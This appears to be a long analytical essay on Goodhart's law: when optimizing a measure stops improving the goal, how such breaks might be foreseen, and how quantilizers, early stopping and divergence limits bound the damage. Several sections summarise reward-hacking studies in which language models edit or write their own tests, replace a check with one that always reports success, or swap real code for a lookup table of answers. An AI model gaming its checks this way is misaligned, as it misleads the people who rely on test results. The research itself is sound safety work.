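The main conclusion still holds. Light-tailed errors that average zero for every value of G do not guarantee that harder selection keeps helping. The author found it worrying that making the error smaller for the best options could do so much damage, and the table shows that it can. But selection still ends with options better than the average of 0, so the example shows wasted effort rather than harm.

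It also shows that knowing an error depends on location is not very informative. The error here changes abruptly at G = 1, as in a regime change, but about two-thirds of all options are noisy and a third are exact, so anyone who checked a few dozen would notice. The break world's error changes just as abruptly, but only among options nobody has tested. When deciding how far to trust a test, it matters more whether the tested options include the change than whether the error is independent of the goal.

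### Where to draw the line

In the original taxonomy, Garrabrant writes that in the simplest case, where the measure M and the goal G are jointly normal, extremal Goodhart goes away but regressional Goodhart does not. The advice also differs. Someone who faces only regressional Goodhart should still take the option with the highest M, because it has the highest expected G. Someone who faces extremal Goodhart should choose an option with a high M, but not so high that it leads somewhere drastically different.

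The rare-error world does not fit either category well, because neither account obviously covers noise that makes the highest scores unreliable. It contains only independent noise, which suggests regressional Goodhart, but choosing the highest M works badly there. Manheim and Garrabrant's simple model of regressional Goodhart avoids this problem because its noise is normally distributed.

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* argues that regressional Goodhart, as the basketball example presents it, is not Goodhart's law at all. If seven-footers are on average better players than people who are 1.91 m tall, height is still as good a measure at the top as it was before, though it was always imperfect. On this view, the name should be kept for failures that go beyond the "irreducible error" that any imperfect correlation brings.

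By that standard, the rare-error world and the break world are examples of Goodhart's law, but the noise world is not. The proposal has the advantage of grouping the cases in which a searcher should stop. However, it also groups a failure that a tester can find in ordinary data with one that a tester cannot.

Another objection in the post is that the taxonomy defines adversarial Goodhart in terms of agents and the other types mostly in terms of statistics, which makes it hard to show that the categories do not overlap. The post's author had largely accepted this as the best that was realistically possible. Manheim replied that the objections had been either conceded or dealt with in later work. Manheim's paper with Garrabrant had divided extremal Goodhart into its two forms and acknowledged that the adversarial type was less clear than the others. Manheim did not argue the point about regressional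 Goodhart in the reply, but the paper gives a reason for keeping that category, calling the effect "the most fundamental" because no inexact measure can avoid it.

A thought experiment in the discussion of Thomas and Kwa's post shows how uncertain the boundaries between types of Goodhart failure are. Suppose people rate research partly by who produced it, and they rate an AI system's papers lower because a machine wrote them, which the system cannot change. To be rated highly, its papers must make up for that penalty, so they may be quite unlike other highly rated papers. The person who proposed the case thought it resembled causal Goodhart. Another commenter called it extremal, because the papers become unusual when ratings are high. The proposer replied that the problem can arise even when the rating is not high.

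The alternative typology that Mateusz wrote up from the ideas of his collaborator Justin handles the three worlds more neatly. It includes errors about the distribution of randomness as well as errors about structure and function. Someone who expected the noise world would be wrong about the distribution if they got the rare-error world, and wrong about the function if they got the break world.

### Whether the goal is defined beyond the break

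All of these comparisons assume that G has a definite value for every option, including options unlike any that people have met. Charlie Steiner doubts this where the goal is what humans value. In *Goodhart: Endgame*, Steiner argues that several accounts of what a person wants can fit the same facts, and that even complete knowledge of the person's brain might not settle which is right. All of these accounts may be acceptable models of the same person, so Steiner does not treat the problem as ordinary uncertainty about which one is true.

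Steiner gives an example in which ten models of someone's tastes score ordinary food similarly, but nine give a strange new meal 2 out of 10 and the last gives it 1,000. An optimizer that used the average would score the meal at about 102 and order it. Steiner thinks the disagreement itself is a sign that the meal lies outside the range in which the models are valid. On this view, an extremal failure is a move to a region where reasonable models of our preferences disagree, and identifying one doesn't require comparing the models with true values.

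For the three worlds, this could mean that nobody is in either the noise world or the break world. One acceptable model of human values might give an option with a score of 6 an expected worth of 4.8, while another gives it −5.2. The two models would agree on scores below 4, so no test there could favour one over the other. If Steiner is right, no test above 4 could either, because there would be no further fact to discover.

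The doubt applies best to outcomes so unfamiliar that people would disagree about them even with all the facts. In those cases someone can at least compare the models with one another before acting, which is easier than comparing any of them with a true goal that may not exist. The doubt applies less well to wind speed above the boundary layer, which has a definite value whether or not anyone has measured it, or to Wadlow's difficulty in walking, which was not a matter of interpretation. Steiner also accepts that in many AI failures people are wrong about what a system will do and would reject the result as soon as they saw it.

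## Whether a break can be foreseen

Clean tests below a break point cannot reveal it. Predicting a break requires something more, such as assuming a shape for the relation between the measure M and the goal G, looking for signals that tend to precede a change, learning what causes the relation, or pushing a sample until it fails. The last approach has the best record with AI systems so far, but only for already known kinds of failure.

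### Assuming a shape

One mild assumption is smoothness. Suppose a tester has measured options up to M = 80, where G is 82 and rises one for one with M. If the slope never changes by more than 0.01 per unit of M, then G must be at least 100 at M = 100 and must keep rising until at least M = 180. But in the earlier two-piece example, G drops by 32 just past M = 80 and is only 70 at M = 100. The tester can check this limit on the slope only within the tested range, so it may not hold beyond M = 80.

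Smoothness also requires a definition of which options are close together. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* notes that a one-line instruction can change a language model's behaviour substantially, while a long addition may change it little.

A tester can extrapolate much further if they know the formula relating G to M. Suppose they know that G = M − cM³ but not the value of c. G peaks at M = 1/√(3c). With the earlier figures, the tester would estimate from 900 noisy measurements at M = 10 that G falls short of M by about 0.1, with a standard error of 0.03. That puts the peak near M = 58, or between 50 and 71 if the estimated shortfall is off by one standard error.

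If the missing term is a multiple of M⁵, the same shortfall at M = 10 means the peak is at M = 21 and G falls to about −600 by M = 58. It would take about 100,000 measurements at M = 5 to distinguish the two formulas.

Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, tested a forecast of this type. If M and G are jointly normal with a correlation of ρ, choosing the best of n options by M should achieve a fraction ρ of what choosing by G would. For a simple learned scorer of short computer programs, the correlation was about 0.50, but the program it rated highest out of 4,096 achieved 0.32 of the possible score. For a language model judging code, the correlation was 0.12, yet its top choice out of 32 achieved 0.74. A rank-based version of the formula predicted the second result to within about 4% but was still off by about 0.14 on the first.

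A weaker assumption is that G changes direction at most once as optimization gets stronger. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) presents a theorem to this effect for best-of-n and similar methods. This leaves the four possible curves mentioned earlier, including the familiar rise and fall.

The theorem is stated for any goal that is bounded and never negative, which is too broad. Suppose G is 1 for options whose M is in the top 10% but not the top 0.1%, 1 again for the top one in 100,000, and 0 for all others. The expected G then rises to 0.95 at 50 draws, falls to 0.06 at 5,000 and climbs almost to 1 at a million. The theorem holds if G itself changes direction at most once as M increases. Even then, a curve that has only risen so far may still peak and fall later.

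Khalaf and colleagues also offer a way to find the peak. Let u be an option's rank by M, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest, and let G(u) be the goal at that rank. For best-of-n, the expected G peaks at the n for which

∫ G(u) × (1 + n ln u) × u^(n−1) du = 0

with the integral running from 0 to 1. Someone who has both scores for a large sample of options can solve this without running any searches. However, the sample has to include options from beyond the break, so the method saves work but does not extrapolate.

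In one test, Khalaf and colleagues took 60,000 responses to a single prompt and set G equal to M for most of them, but made G fall as M rose among the top scorers. The method found the peak created by this built-in regime change. In their other experiments, with trained reward models, some curves rose and then fell, but they did not isolate the reasons, so those curves show a decline without establishing a regime change.

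### Early-warning signals

Researchers have looked for general signs that a lake, a climate or another system is close to tipping from one state into another. *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (Scheffer et al., 2009) reviews two of the main signs, slower recovery from disturbances and rising variance.

Slower recovery and rising variance both come from a weakening pull towards the current state. Suppose random shocks with a variance of 1 push a system away from its resting point, and at each step it keeps a fraction φ of its displacement. Its variance is then 1/(1 − φ²). When φ is 0.5, half of any displacement disappears in one step and the variance is 1.3. When φ is 0.9, the same recovery takes about 7 steps and the variance is 5.3. At 0.99, it takes 69 steps and the variance is 50. An observer could notice this trend without knowing what was weakening the pull.

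The signals suit transitions in which conditions change slowly and the pull back to the current state gradually vanishes. A standard example is a clear lake that slowly accumulates nutrients until it turns murky. *Regime shifts in ecological systems can occur with no warning* (Hastings and Wysham, 2010) showed that ecological models with more complicated dynamics can shift abruptly without either signal.

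Ditlevsen and Johnsen (2010), in *Tipping points*, looked for warning signals before the abrupt warmings that Greenland ice cores record from the last ice age. They found none, and concluded that random fluctuations had probably set off the jumps. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early warning signals and the prosecutor's fallacy*, criticized looking for warnings only in systems known to have collapsed. They simulated systems that could collapse purely by chance, and found that the usual statistics gave false alarms unusually often in the systems that did collapse.

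These signals do not appear when one selects among options. An option does not recover from a disturbance, and in the earlier break world the errors have the same spread at M = 1 as at M = 3.9, just below the break. A training run unfolds over time, so a warning is at least conceivable there.

Reddy M and Karmakar tested another kind of warning signal during a training run. Every 25 steps, they ran a tenth of the programs the model had recently written and compared the results with the reward model's scores. They had predicted that the average discrepancy would track the gap between M and G with a rank correlation of at least 0.5, but over 15 checks the correlation was 0.06. The checks were still useful because Reddy M and Karmakar also retrained the reward model on the results, which prevented most of the damage.

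### Knowing the cause

The economist Robert Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) that a relation fitted under one policy can fail under another, because people change their behaviour when the policy changes. This became known as the Lucas critique. He proposed modelling the causes of people's decisions, hoping that those causes would stay the same under a new policy.

Suppose unemployment is 5% when inflation matches what people expect, and falls by half a percentage point for each point of unexpected inflation. For years people expect 2% inflation, while actual inflation varies between 0% and 4%. An economist who plots the two gets a straight line, with unemployment equal to 6 minus half of inflation. The line predicts that 8% inflation would bring unemployment down to 2%. But if the government holds inflation at 8%, people come to expect it, and unemployment returns to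 5%.

A model that includes expectations predicts this failure without any data on high inflation. The old data could not have shown that this model was better than the straight line, because expected inflation was constant throughout. The economist would have to know from other evidence that people notice lasting inflation and plan for it. The failure also does not require an extreme value. A permanent rate of 3% would also leave unemployment at 5%, while the line predicts 4.5%. In this respect, the critique is closer to causal Goodhart than to extremal Goodhart.

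Modelling the causes helps to foresee a break only if the modeller has identified the right ones. In *Are "Deep" Parameters Stable?* (1999), Estrella and Fuhrer found that some models built on people's expectations were less stable across policy changes than simpler models fitted to past data.

Knowing how a developer trained an AI system can help in a similar way. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave language models arithmetic puzzles and let them edit the file that tested their answers. M was whether the test passed, and G was whether the answer was right. The researchers trained eight models with reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. Two learned reward hacking, meaning that they earned a high M by exploiting a flaw in the measure. The others got better at the puzzles.

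Khalifa and colleagues then gave the models that had not cheated preliminary training on about 15,600 worked examples, of which 1.2% contained cheating. When reinforcement learning began, these models still almost never cheated, so a short behavioural test would have found little. Two of them, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, went on to cheat on 80% to 90% of puzzles at their peaks. Inspecting the examples would have given a better warning than only testing the models, though an imperfect one, since Llama-3.1-8B had the same preparation and hardly cheated.

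This is a regime change because a model that rewrites the test passes for a different reason than one that solves the puzzle. The models also cheated in different ways, one by changing the target number to something it could reach and another by replacing the check with a line that always reported success.

### Breaking a sample

Engineers deal with a similar problem whenever they use steel. Suppose a mild steel has a stiffness of 200 GPa and a yield stress of 250 MPa. A one-metre bar stretches by 0.5 mm under a stress of 100 MPa, 1 mm under 200 MPa and 1.25 mm under 250 MPa. Up to that point, the stretch is proportional to the stress, and the bar springs back when the load comes off.

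Beyond the yield stress, planes of atoms slip past one another and the bar stretches permanently. At 400 MPa, close to the most that many mild steels can bear, the straight line predicts a stretch of 2 mm, but the bar typically stretches more than 100 mm.

A laboratory would find the limit in minutes by pulling one bar until it broke, whereas testing a thousand bars at up to 200 MPa would produce only straight stress-strain lines and no sign of the limit. Testing to failure works because a bar in the testing machine yields for the same reason as a bar in a bridge, the machine can pull harder than the bridge ever will, the damage is easy to see, and a broken bar costs little.

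Breaking a sample of steel shows only how it fails under the conditions of the test. Several American Liberty ships cracked in cold water during the Second World War because their steel became brittle at low temperatures. Tests in a warm laboratory would not have shown this.

Developers can test an AI system to failure under similar conditions. Unlike a steel bar, a model can be copied exactly, and ruining a copy wastes only computing time. But developers must be able to tell when G has fallen, which is easy if G is whether a program runs correctly and hard if G is whether advice was wise. The failure must also stay contained, and the copy must have the same options as the finished system. Testing to failure therefore suits a coding model in a sealed environment much better than a system whose failure would be irreversible.

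Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) come closest to the steel test in *SimHack*. They trained language models on programming problems with known loopholes. In one version, a model could write its own tests and pass them. They defined the onset of reward hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the model's attempts were hacks.

The researchers let ten training runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model continue long enough to show how hacking spreads, then fitted a simulator to the results. For each problem, the simulator tracks the probability of a correct answer, a hack or some other failure. At each step it samples some attempts, makes the better-rewarded kinds more likely and spreads part of the change to other problems.

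The simulator then predicted the onset for a model with 4 billion parameters under eight unseen training plans. Its predictions of the median onset were off by 11.3% on average. Estimates from five real runs of the larger model under the same plan were off by 23.5%, because the onset varies widely from run to run. The rate of hacking before training predicted the onset poorly, since some models that hacked more at the start took longer to reach it.

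The simulator also helped Deng and colleagues choose four new orderings of the training problems. In real runs, these delayed the onset by 96.6% on average compared with four standard orderings. Deng and colleagues did forecast a change in kind, from solving problems to exploiting the tests. But the larger model trained on the same pool of problems, and the researchers knew about the loopholes and could detect their use.

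### The sudden drops of 2022

The best-known evidence that breaks can be sudden comes from Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They designed nine faulty measures for four simulated environments: road traffic, a city's response to COVID-19, the Atari game Riverraid, and insulin treatment for a patient with diabetes. They then trained systems of different sizes on each measure and checked how G changed.

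| Environment | Fault in the measure | G in larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty for acceleration too small | No fall |
| Traffic | Penalty for lane changes too small | Sudden fall |
| Traffic | Average speed in place of commute time | Sudden fall |
| Traffic | Speed monitored only near the merge | Sudden fall |
| COVID-19 | Penalty for harm to health too small | No fall |
| COVID-19 | Political cost left out | Sudden fall |
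| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No fall |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting included | No fall |
| Insulin | Health risk in place of cost | Fall, but not sudden |

Pan and colleagues varied capability mainly by changing the number of parameters, by a factor of between a hundred and ten thousand. As further checks, they trained some systems for longer, let simulated cars control their acceleration more finely, and gave the COVID-19 system more test results. In Riverraid, longer training raised G at first and then lowered it, although G had not fallen this way as model size increased.

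In one traffic task, the system controlled a car joining a motorway. Smaller models let the car merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger models stopped it on the slip road. The average speed rose because the many cars already on the motorway no longer had to slow down, but the average commute got longer because the stopped car never got anywhere. This is a regime change in behaviour, since the larger models raised M in a way that the smaller ones did not. The COVID-19 case is similar but milder. Larger models imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both illness and average restrictions low but was politically damaging.

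These breaks came at a certain model size, not at a known value of M, and "sudden" means only that G fell sharply between two of the sizes tested. The merging task was the only one in which M and G were negatively correlated, so a developer who checked G would have had a warning. In most of the other tasks, the correlation was clearly positive.

Pan and colleagues concluded that extrapolating trends would not catch every such failure, and tested some simple detectors. Each detector compared a system's actions with those of a smaller, trusted system and gave higher scores for larger differences. The researchers measured how often a randomly chosen bad system scored higher than a randomly chosen acceptable one, so guessing would give 50%.

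The three detectors scored between 45% and 89% across five tasks. The best detector for each task scored at least 71%, but each detector scored below 60% on at least one task, and nobody could have known beforehand which to use. The detectors also needed a finished system to examine, so they could identify a break that had already happened but could not predict the next one.

### What later experiments add

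Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) found the opposite relation between capability and failure in *SpecBench*. They gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, with visible tests of single features and hidden tests of the same features in combination. Nearly all the agents did very well on the visible tests, but stronger models had smaller gaps between visible and hidden results. The gaps were larger on longer tasks, and their 90th percentile rose by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in program size.

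Most of these gaps are not regime changes. They arose because an agent wrote separate code for each feature and the pieces failed to work together, which the visible tests did not check. In the one case that does qualify, an agent wrote a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search then replaced it with a lookup table of stored answers, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

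The results of Zhao and colleagues need not conflict with those from 2022. In the traffic experiments, larger models became able to raise M in a harmful way, while in *SpecBench* stronger models became able to do the work properly. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) supports this explanation. In its experiments, models solved problems honestly for a while and then returned to hacking. They returned sooner when the researchers allowed fewer correct solutions to count towards training. With easier problems, one of two models never returned to hacking. To predict a break, a developer therefore needs to know both how capable the system is and how hard it is for the system to earn a high M honestly.

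The same method can give different curves in different settings. In a very small programming language, Reddy M and Karmakar selected programs with a learned scorer. G rose until about 512 samples and had fallen to 0.10 by 2,048, compared with 0.08 for a random program. Because G stayed above the random level, ordinary tail divergence could explain the decline. They had predicted a similar collapse for a simple scorer in a much richer language, but G levelled off at about 0.19. With a stronger scorer, G was still rising at 4,096 samples.

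The training experiment looks more like a change in kind, though it was only a single run. A model trained against a fixed reward model reached a G of 0.617, then fell to 0.063 while M kept rising. By the end, its answers had shrunk to degenerate fragments of about 17 tokens.

Other breaks have no clear starting point. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that models began exploiting planted biases gradually, so it gives a range of training steps for each onset. Models tended to start exploiting biases about tone and wording early, while self-praise tended to appear later.

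In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) looked for warnings by questioning a coding model while training it against tests with three planted flaws. At intervals, they showed the model a fixed set of solutions and asked whether each was correct, whether the flawed tests would accept it, and how it exploited their flaws. Their combined score was the share of known cheating solutions for which the model did well on all three questions.

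| Training step | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 | The model began to judge correctness |
| 47 | It began to predict what the flawed tests accept |
| About 100 | G peaked, at a pass rate of 0.49 |
| 103 | It began to identify exploits |
| 124 | The combined score passed 0.35 |
| 164 | Sustained hacking began |

The combined score gave about 40 steps' warning of sustained hacking. It also added information beyond the models' current behaviour. Among models that were cheating less than 5% of the time, those with high scores were cheating 37% of the time 20 steps later. But G peaked about 24 steps before the score passed 0.35, as solutions that met only part of the specification became more common, and it eventually fell to 0.12. The score therefore warned of the shift to sustained hacking but not of the start of G's decline, and it required examples of the cheating in advance.

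Beigi and colleagues also showed that good behaviour can be misleading. When they switched a cheating model from flawed tests to complete ones, its cheating rate fell from 40% to 3%, but its combined score hardly changed. When they brought back the flawed tests, sustained cheating resumed within 22 steps, whereas it had taken 164 the first time.

### The claim that the break point cannot be located

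*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that nobody can locate the break point of a general-purpose AI system in advance. Training never produces a system that perfectly satisfies its objective, and no written objective fully captures what the developers want, so there is always some error. By the theorems on tail divergence, the outcome depends mainly on the tail of that error. To know the tail, developers would need a mathematical description of G, which they do not have.

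The argument is based on tail statistics rather than an experiment, so it does not demonstrate a regime change. It is strongest for rare options, because we cannot be certain from any finite sample what a larger search would find.

However, developers can often judge individual results without a formula for G, so they can find breaks that are common enough to appear in a sample, as in Khalaf and colleagues' method. The argument also gives little reason to expect the worst outcome. Maier and colleagues consider severe failure a plausible default because the error can grow in the many directions that the measure does not constrain. But an unknown tail need not be heavy, and most of the reward models that researchers have measured appear to have light tails.

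*SimHack* is a narrow counterexample to the general claim. It predicted the onset of hacking before the larger model's training began, but Deng and colleagues already knew what the failure would look like.

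## Whether limiting optimization avoids the break

The simplest way to avoid an unknown break point is to stay within the range of values already tried. A basketball scout who chooses only players of heights that earlier scouts have tried does not need to know where height stops helping, and will never pick Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record. Unlike a forecast, this rule also protects against breaks that nobody has imagined.

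However, real options differ in many ways besides their score, so someone has to define what counts as staying inside the tested range. Researchers have proposed several definitions that come with valid proofs, but each proof relies on a number that ordinary tests may not reveal. Each definition also excludes good options that nobody has tried.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the quantilizer in 2015. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the work, describes it as a compromise between a human and a maximizer. It works in four steps:

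1. Someone supplies a trusted distribution, Q, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take them.
2. The quantilizer ranks these options by M.
3. It discards all but the top fraction f, counted by probability under Q.
4. It picks at random from the rest, in proportion to Q.

No option can become more than 1/f times as likely as it was under Q, and this gives the guarantee. Let P(x) be the probability that the quantilizer picks option x, and let h(x) be the amount by which M overestimates G for that option, or zero if it does not. If the average of h under Q is at most c, then

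Σ P(x) h(x) ≤ Σ (Q(x)/f) h(x) ≤ c/f

The expected overestimation is therefore at most c/f, whichever options M overestimates. Demski and Garrabrant explain that in the worst case, all the overestimation falls on the options the quantilizer keeps.

Suppose M and G both run from 0 to 1, M is uniform under Q, and c is 0.01.

| Top fraction kept | Average M | Limit on expected overestimation | Guaranteed average G |
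|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.95 | 0.1 | 0.85 |
| 1% | 0.995 | 1 | None |
| 0.1% | 0.9995 | 10 | None |

Keeping the top 1% of options instead of the top 10% raises the average M by less than 0.05 and loses the whole guarantee. If the top 1% of options are all worthless loopholes and M is exact everywhere else, the average overestimation under Q is only about 0.01, but a quantilizer that keeps the top 1% would always pick a loophole. One that keeps the top 10% would pick one a tenth of the time.

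By the same reasoning, quantilizing limits any harm that M doesn't measure. MIRI's example is a system built to make money on the stock market, whether or not it causes a crash. If a human trader's ordinary actions would cause a crash one time in a million, a quantilizer that keeps the top 10% of those actions would cause one at most one time in 100,000.

Taylor also showed that quantilizing is the best strategy with this guarantee. Any single option might account for all the harm, so a chooser can guarantee at most 1/f times the original harm only if it makes no option more than 1/f times as likely. A quantilizer gets the highest expected M under that cap by giving the top-ranked options their full allowance. Best-of-n makes no option more than n times as likely, but its expected M is lower than that of a quantilizer with the same cap. If M is standard normal, best-of-100 gives an expected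 M of 2.5, and picking from the top 1% gives 2.7.

### Objections to quantilizers

Demski and Garrabrant warn that adjusting the fraction f seems to improve results until a failure that may be sudden. The earlier example, in which G drops by 10 once M passes 4, shows how this can happen if M is standard normal under the trusted distribution.

| Top fraction kept | Average M | Chance of passing the break | Expected G |
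|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.7 | 0.3% | 2.6 |
| 0.1% | 3.4 | 3% | 3.1 |
| 0.01% | 4.0 | 32% | 0.8 |
| 0.001% | 4.5 | 100% | −5.5 |

Someone who went from 1% to 0.1% would see better results and have about a two in three chance of seeing no failure in a dozen trials. Going to 0.01% would lose most of the gain, and going to 0.001% would be disastrous.

In principle, a person who can tolerate an expected overestimation of r should use the bound to set f to c/r. But Demski and Garrabrant ask how anyone would estimate c or choose r. Suppose a tester checks 1,000 options from the trusted distribution and finds that M is exact every time. The tester can then be 95% confident that M overestimates fewer than 0.3% of options. If no overestimate can exceed some amount L, then c is below 0.003L, and a quantilizer that keeps the top 10% overestimates by less than 0.03L on average. If nobody knows how large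 an overestimate can be, the test results don't limit c.

A quantilizer also needs a trusted distribution of actions to sample from. Human behaviour is the obvious candidate, but a developer would normally use a model trained to imitate people, and its rare actions may differ from theirs. A quantilizer draws heavily on rare actions if they score highly on the measure M. The guarantee also depends on how safe the distribution is. If people's ordinary actions already carry a 5% risk of disaster, sampling from the top 10% allows a risk of up to 50%.

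MIRI notes that quantilizers do badly in repeated games. Suppose a person takes an unusual step one time in ten, and that step scores highest on M. A quantilizer that keeps the top 10% will take it every time. The person would take the step ten times in a row only once in ten billion attempts, so if harm comes only from the full sequence, the quantilizer makes that harm ten billion times as likely. Ranking whole plans instead of single steps would restore the bound, but the quantilizer could then optimize each step only slightly.

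A limited optimizer might also build an unlimited one. MIRI answers that a quantilizer will rarely do this if such actions are rare in the trusted distribution. That protection would be weak if the distribution were based on the actions of software engineers, who routinely build optimizers. Demski and Garrabrant add that a quantilizer has no special reason to preserve quantilization when it improves itself or builds a successor.

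Quantilizing is easy when a developer can sample options from the trusted distribution. The developer can, for example, draw 1,000 options and pick at random from the ten with the highest M. Training a system to quantilize in its own planning is harder, and a comment on Forethought's newsletter calls this an open problem.

### Stopping early

A developer can also limit how long the optimization runs. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) derives a rule for when to stop. The rule requires an upper bound on how far the measure can differ from the goal, but it doesn't require a trusted distribution.

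A policy is a rule for how to act in each state of an environment, and it can be described by how often it takes each action in each state. Its average M and average G are both weighted sums of these frequencies. Described this way, the possible policies form a solid with flat faces. M and G each rise fastest in one direction, and θ is the angle between those two directions.

An optimizer that starts inside the solid moves straight in M's direction. If θ is less than 90°, G rises as well. Once the optimizer reaches a face, it can only slide along that face in a direction that still raises M, and this may lower G. Each new face turns the path further from M's direction, so M rises less per unit of distance.

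The developer can use this slowing to decide when to stop. If the path makes an angle φ with M's direction, M rises at cos φ times its fastest possible rate. The goal's direction could be up to θ from M's, on the side away from the path, so its angle to the path could be as large as φ + θ. G can fall only if that total is more than 90°, or equivalently if cos φ is less than sin θ. The developer should therefore stop when M is rising at less than sin θ times its fastest rate.

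Suppose θ is at most 30°, so the threshold is half the fastest rate. The path first follows M's direction exactly, then slides along a face at 40° to it, where M rises at 77% of its fastest rate. The developer stops before the next face, which is at 70°, because M would rise there at only 34% of its fastest rate. If G's direction is 30° from M's on the far side, continuing would make G fall slowly. If it is 30° away on the near side, stopping gives up a rise in G at 77% of its own fastest rate.

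If the limit on θ is correct, the rule guarantees that G never falls during the optimization. It also picks the point on the path with the best worst-case G. Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small simulated environments such as grids, trees and randomly generated worlds, with measures that mixed the goal with an unrelated reward. G rose and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments, and the stopping rule prevented all of these falls.

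On average, the early-stopping rule lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the size and type of environment. In the other 80.7% of experiments, optimizing to the end would have done no harm, so stopping early could only have lost reward. Karwowski and colleagues recommend the method mainly where avoiding a decline is essential.

If the true angle is larger than the developer's limit, the worst case is as bad as optimizing with no rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from how the developer trained the measure, or from expensive expert judgements of G. But the angle depends on every action in every state, including those nobody has tried. Suppose a system chooses once among 100 actions, and M scores half of them at 1 and half at −1. If G matches M on every action, the angle is 0°. If one of the actions that M scores at 1 is really worth −9, the angle is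 48°, and testing the other 99 would not reveal the difference.

### Limits on distance from a reference policy

Developers often use a KL penalty to keep a system close to a reference policy, such as a language model's base model, but this can fail when the measure has a heavy tail. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, prove that a different distance, called the chi-squared divergence, does limit the damage:

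χ² = Σ P(x)²/Q(x) − 1

Here Q(x) is how often the reference policy produces x, and P(x) is how often the new policy does. Let r be the correlation between M and G under the reference policy. Let ΔM and ΔG be the changes in their averages, measured in standard deviations under the reference policy. The theorem states that

ΔG ≥ (ΔM − √((1 − r²) χ²)) / r

The proof is short:

1. Put M and G in standard units, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy. The remainder M − rG then has an average of 0 and a variance of 1 − r².
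2. When the policy changes, the average of any quantity moves by at most its standard deviation under the reference policy times √χ². This is a case of the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.
3. The average remainder under the new policy is therefore at most √((1 − r²) χ²).
4. That average is also ΔM − rΔG, and rearranging gives the theorem.

KL divergence gives no limit like the one in step 2. Suppose the reference policy gives a certain response once in a trillion times, and M overestimates it by a million. This response adds only 1 to the variance of the error under the reference policy. If the new policy gives the response once in 1,000 times, the average error rises by 1,000, but the KL divergence is only about 0.02. The χ² divergence is about a million, and its square root allows for the change of 1,000.

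The two distances can rank policies in opposite orders. In the example with a break at 4, a developer could raise the average M to 2.67 either by picking at random from the top 1% or by multiplying each option's probability by e^(λM), with λ set to 2.67, and rescaling. The best policy under a KL penalty has the second form.

| | Top 1% at random | Reweighting by e^(λM) |
|---|---|---|
| Average M | 2.67 | 2.67 |
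| KL divergence | 4.6 | 3.6 |
| χ² divergence | 99 | 1,200 |
| Chance of passing the break | 0.3% | 9% |
| Expected G | 2.6 | 1.8 |

The reweighted policy is closer to the reference by KL divergence, but it passes the break about 30 times as often.

For a quantilizer, χ² is 1/f − 1, so the theorem also shows how much a correlation alone can guarantee. If M is normal and r is 0.9, keeping the top 10% guarantees that G rises by at least 0.5 standard deviations, but keeping the top 1% guarantees only that G falls by no more than 1.9 standard deviations. Guaranteeing a substantial gain from keeping the top 1% requires a correlation of about 0.99.

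Laidlaw and colleagues limit both the situations a system reaches and the choices it makes in them. In a simulation of a patient with diabetes, a policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step than the reference policy makes similar choices, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. They prove that limiting only the choices cannot guarantee an improvement. When a language model gives a single answer to a prompt, the two kinds of limit are the same.

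They trained systems on faulty measures in five environments. The table gives the median G, and higher is better.

| Environment | Reference policy | No limit | KL limit on choices | χ² limit on situations and choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
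| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

The χ² limit beat both the reference policy and unlimited optimization in all five cases. However, these results use the strength that worked best for each limit as judged by the true G, which a developer would not normally know. The advantage of χ² over KL is also less clear than the advantage of limiting situations. In the pandemic simulation, a KL limit on situations did best, at −10.24, and for the language model χ² and KL differed little.

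The theorem applies only if the new policy never does anything that the reference policy never does, so it cannot help when the only way to improve is to reach a situation the reference policy never reaches. It also helps little when the reference policy succeeds very rarely. Suppose the reference policy solves a problem one time in 100. A new policy could solve it every time with a χ² of 99. If the reference policy solves it once in a trillion times, the same χ² allows a success rate of only about one in 100,000. The limit is therefore useful mainly when the reference policy is already capable. Laidlaw and colleagues also show that a near-optimal reference policy leads to a near-optimal result, provided the bound does not fall below zero.

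### Preserving what goes with good outcomes

Stuart Armstrong, formerly of the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, has proposed limiting unfamiliar outcomes instead of unfamiliar actions. In his example, an AI system learns to treat cancer from records of surgeons cutting out growths, each scored by roughly how many cancerous cells remained. The system can cut out growths with a scalpel, as the surgeons did, or remove them more effectively with a laser. It can also dissolve the patient in acid, which leaves no cancer cells.

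A system that imitates the surgeons will use a scalpel, while one that maximizes the score will use acid. A laser is better than either, but the records include neither lasers nor acid. To distinguish the laser from the acid, Armstrong would have the system study what else correlates with a high score. Patients whose operations went well tend to survive, live for years, thank the surgeon and pay more tax. They are also more likely to develop dementia, because they live longer, and to complain about pain, because they have no worse problems to report.

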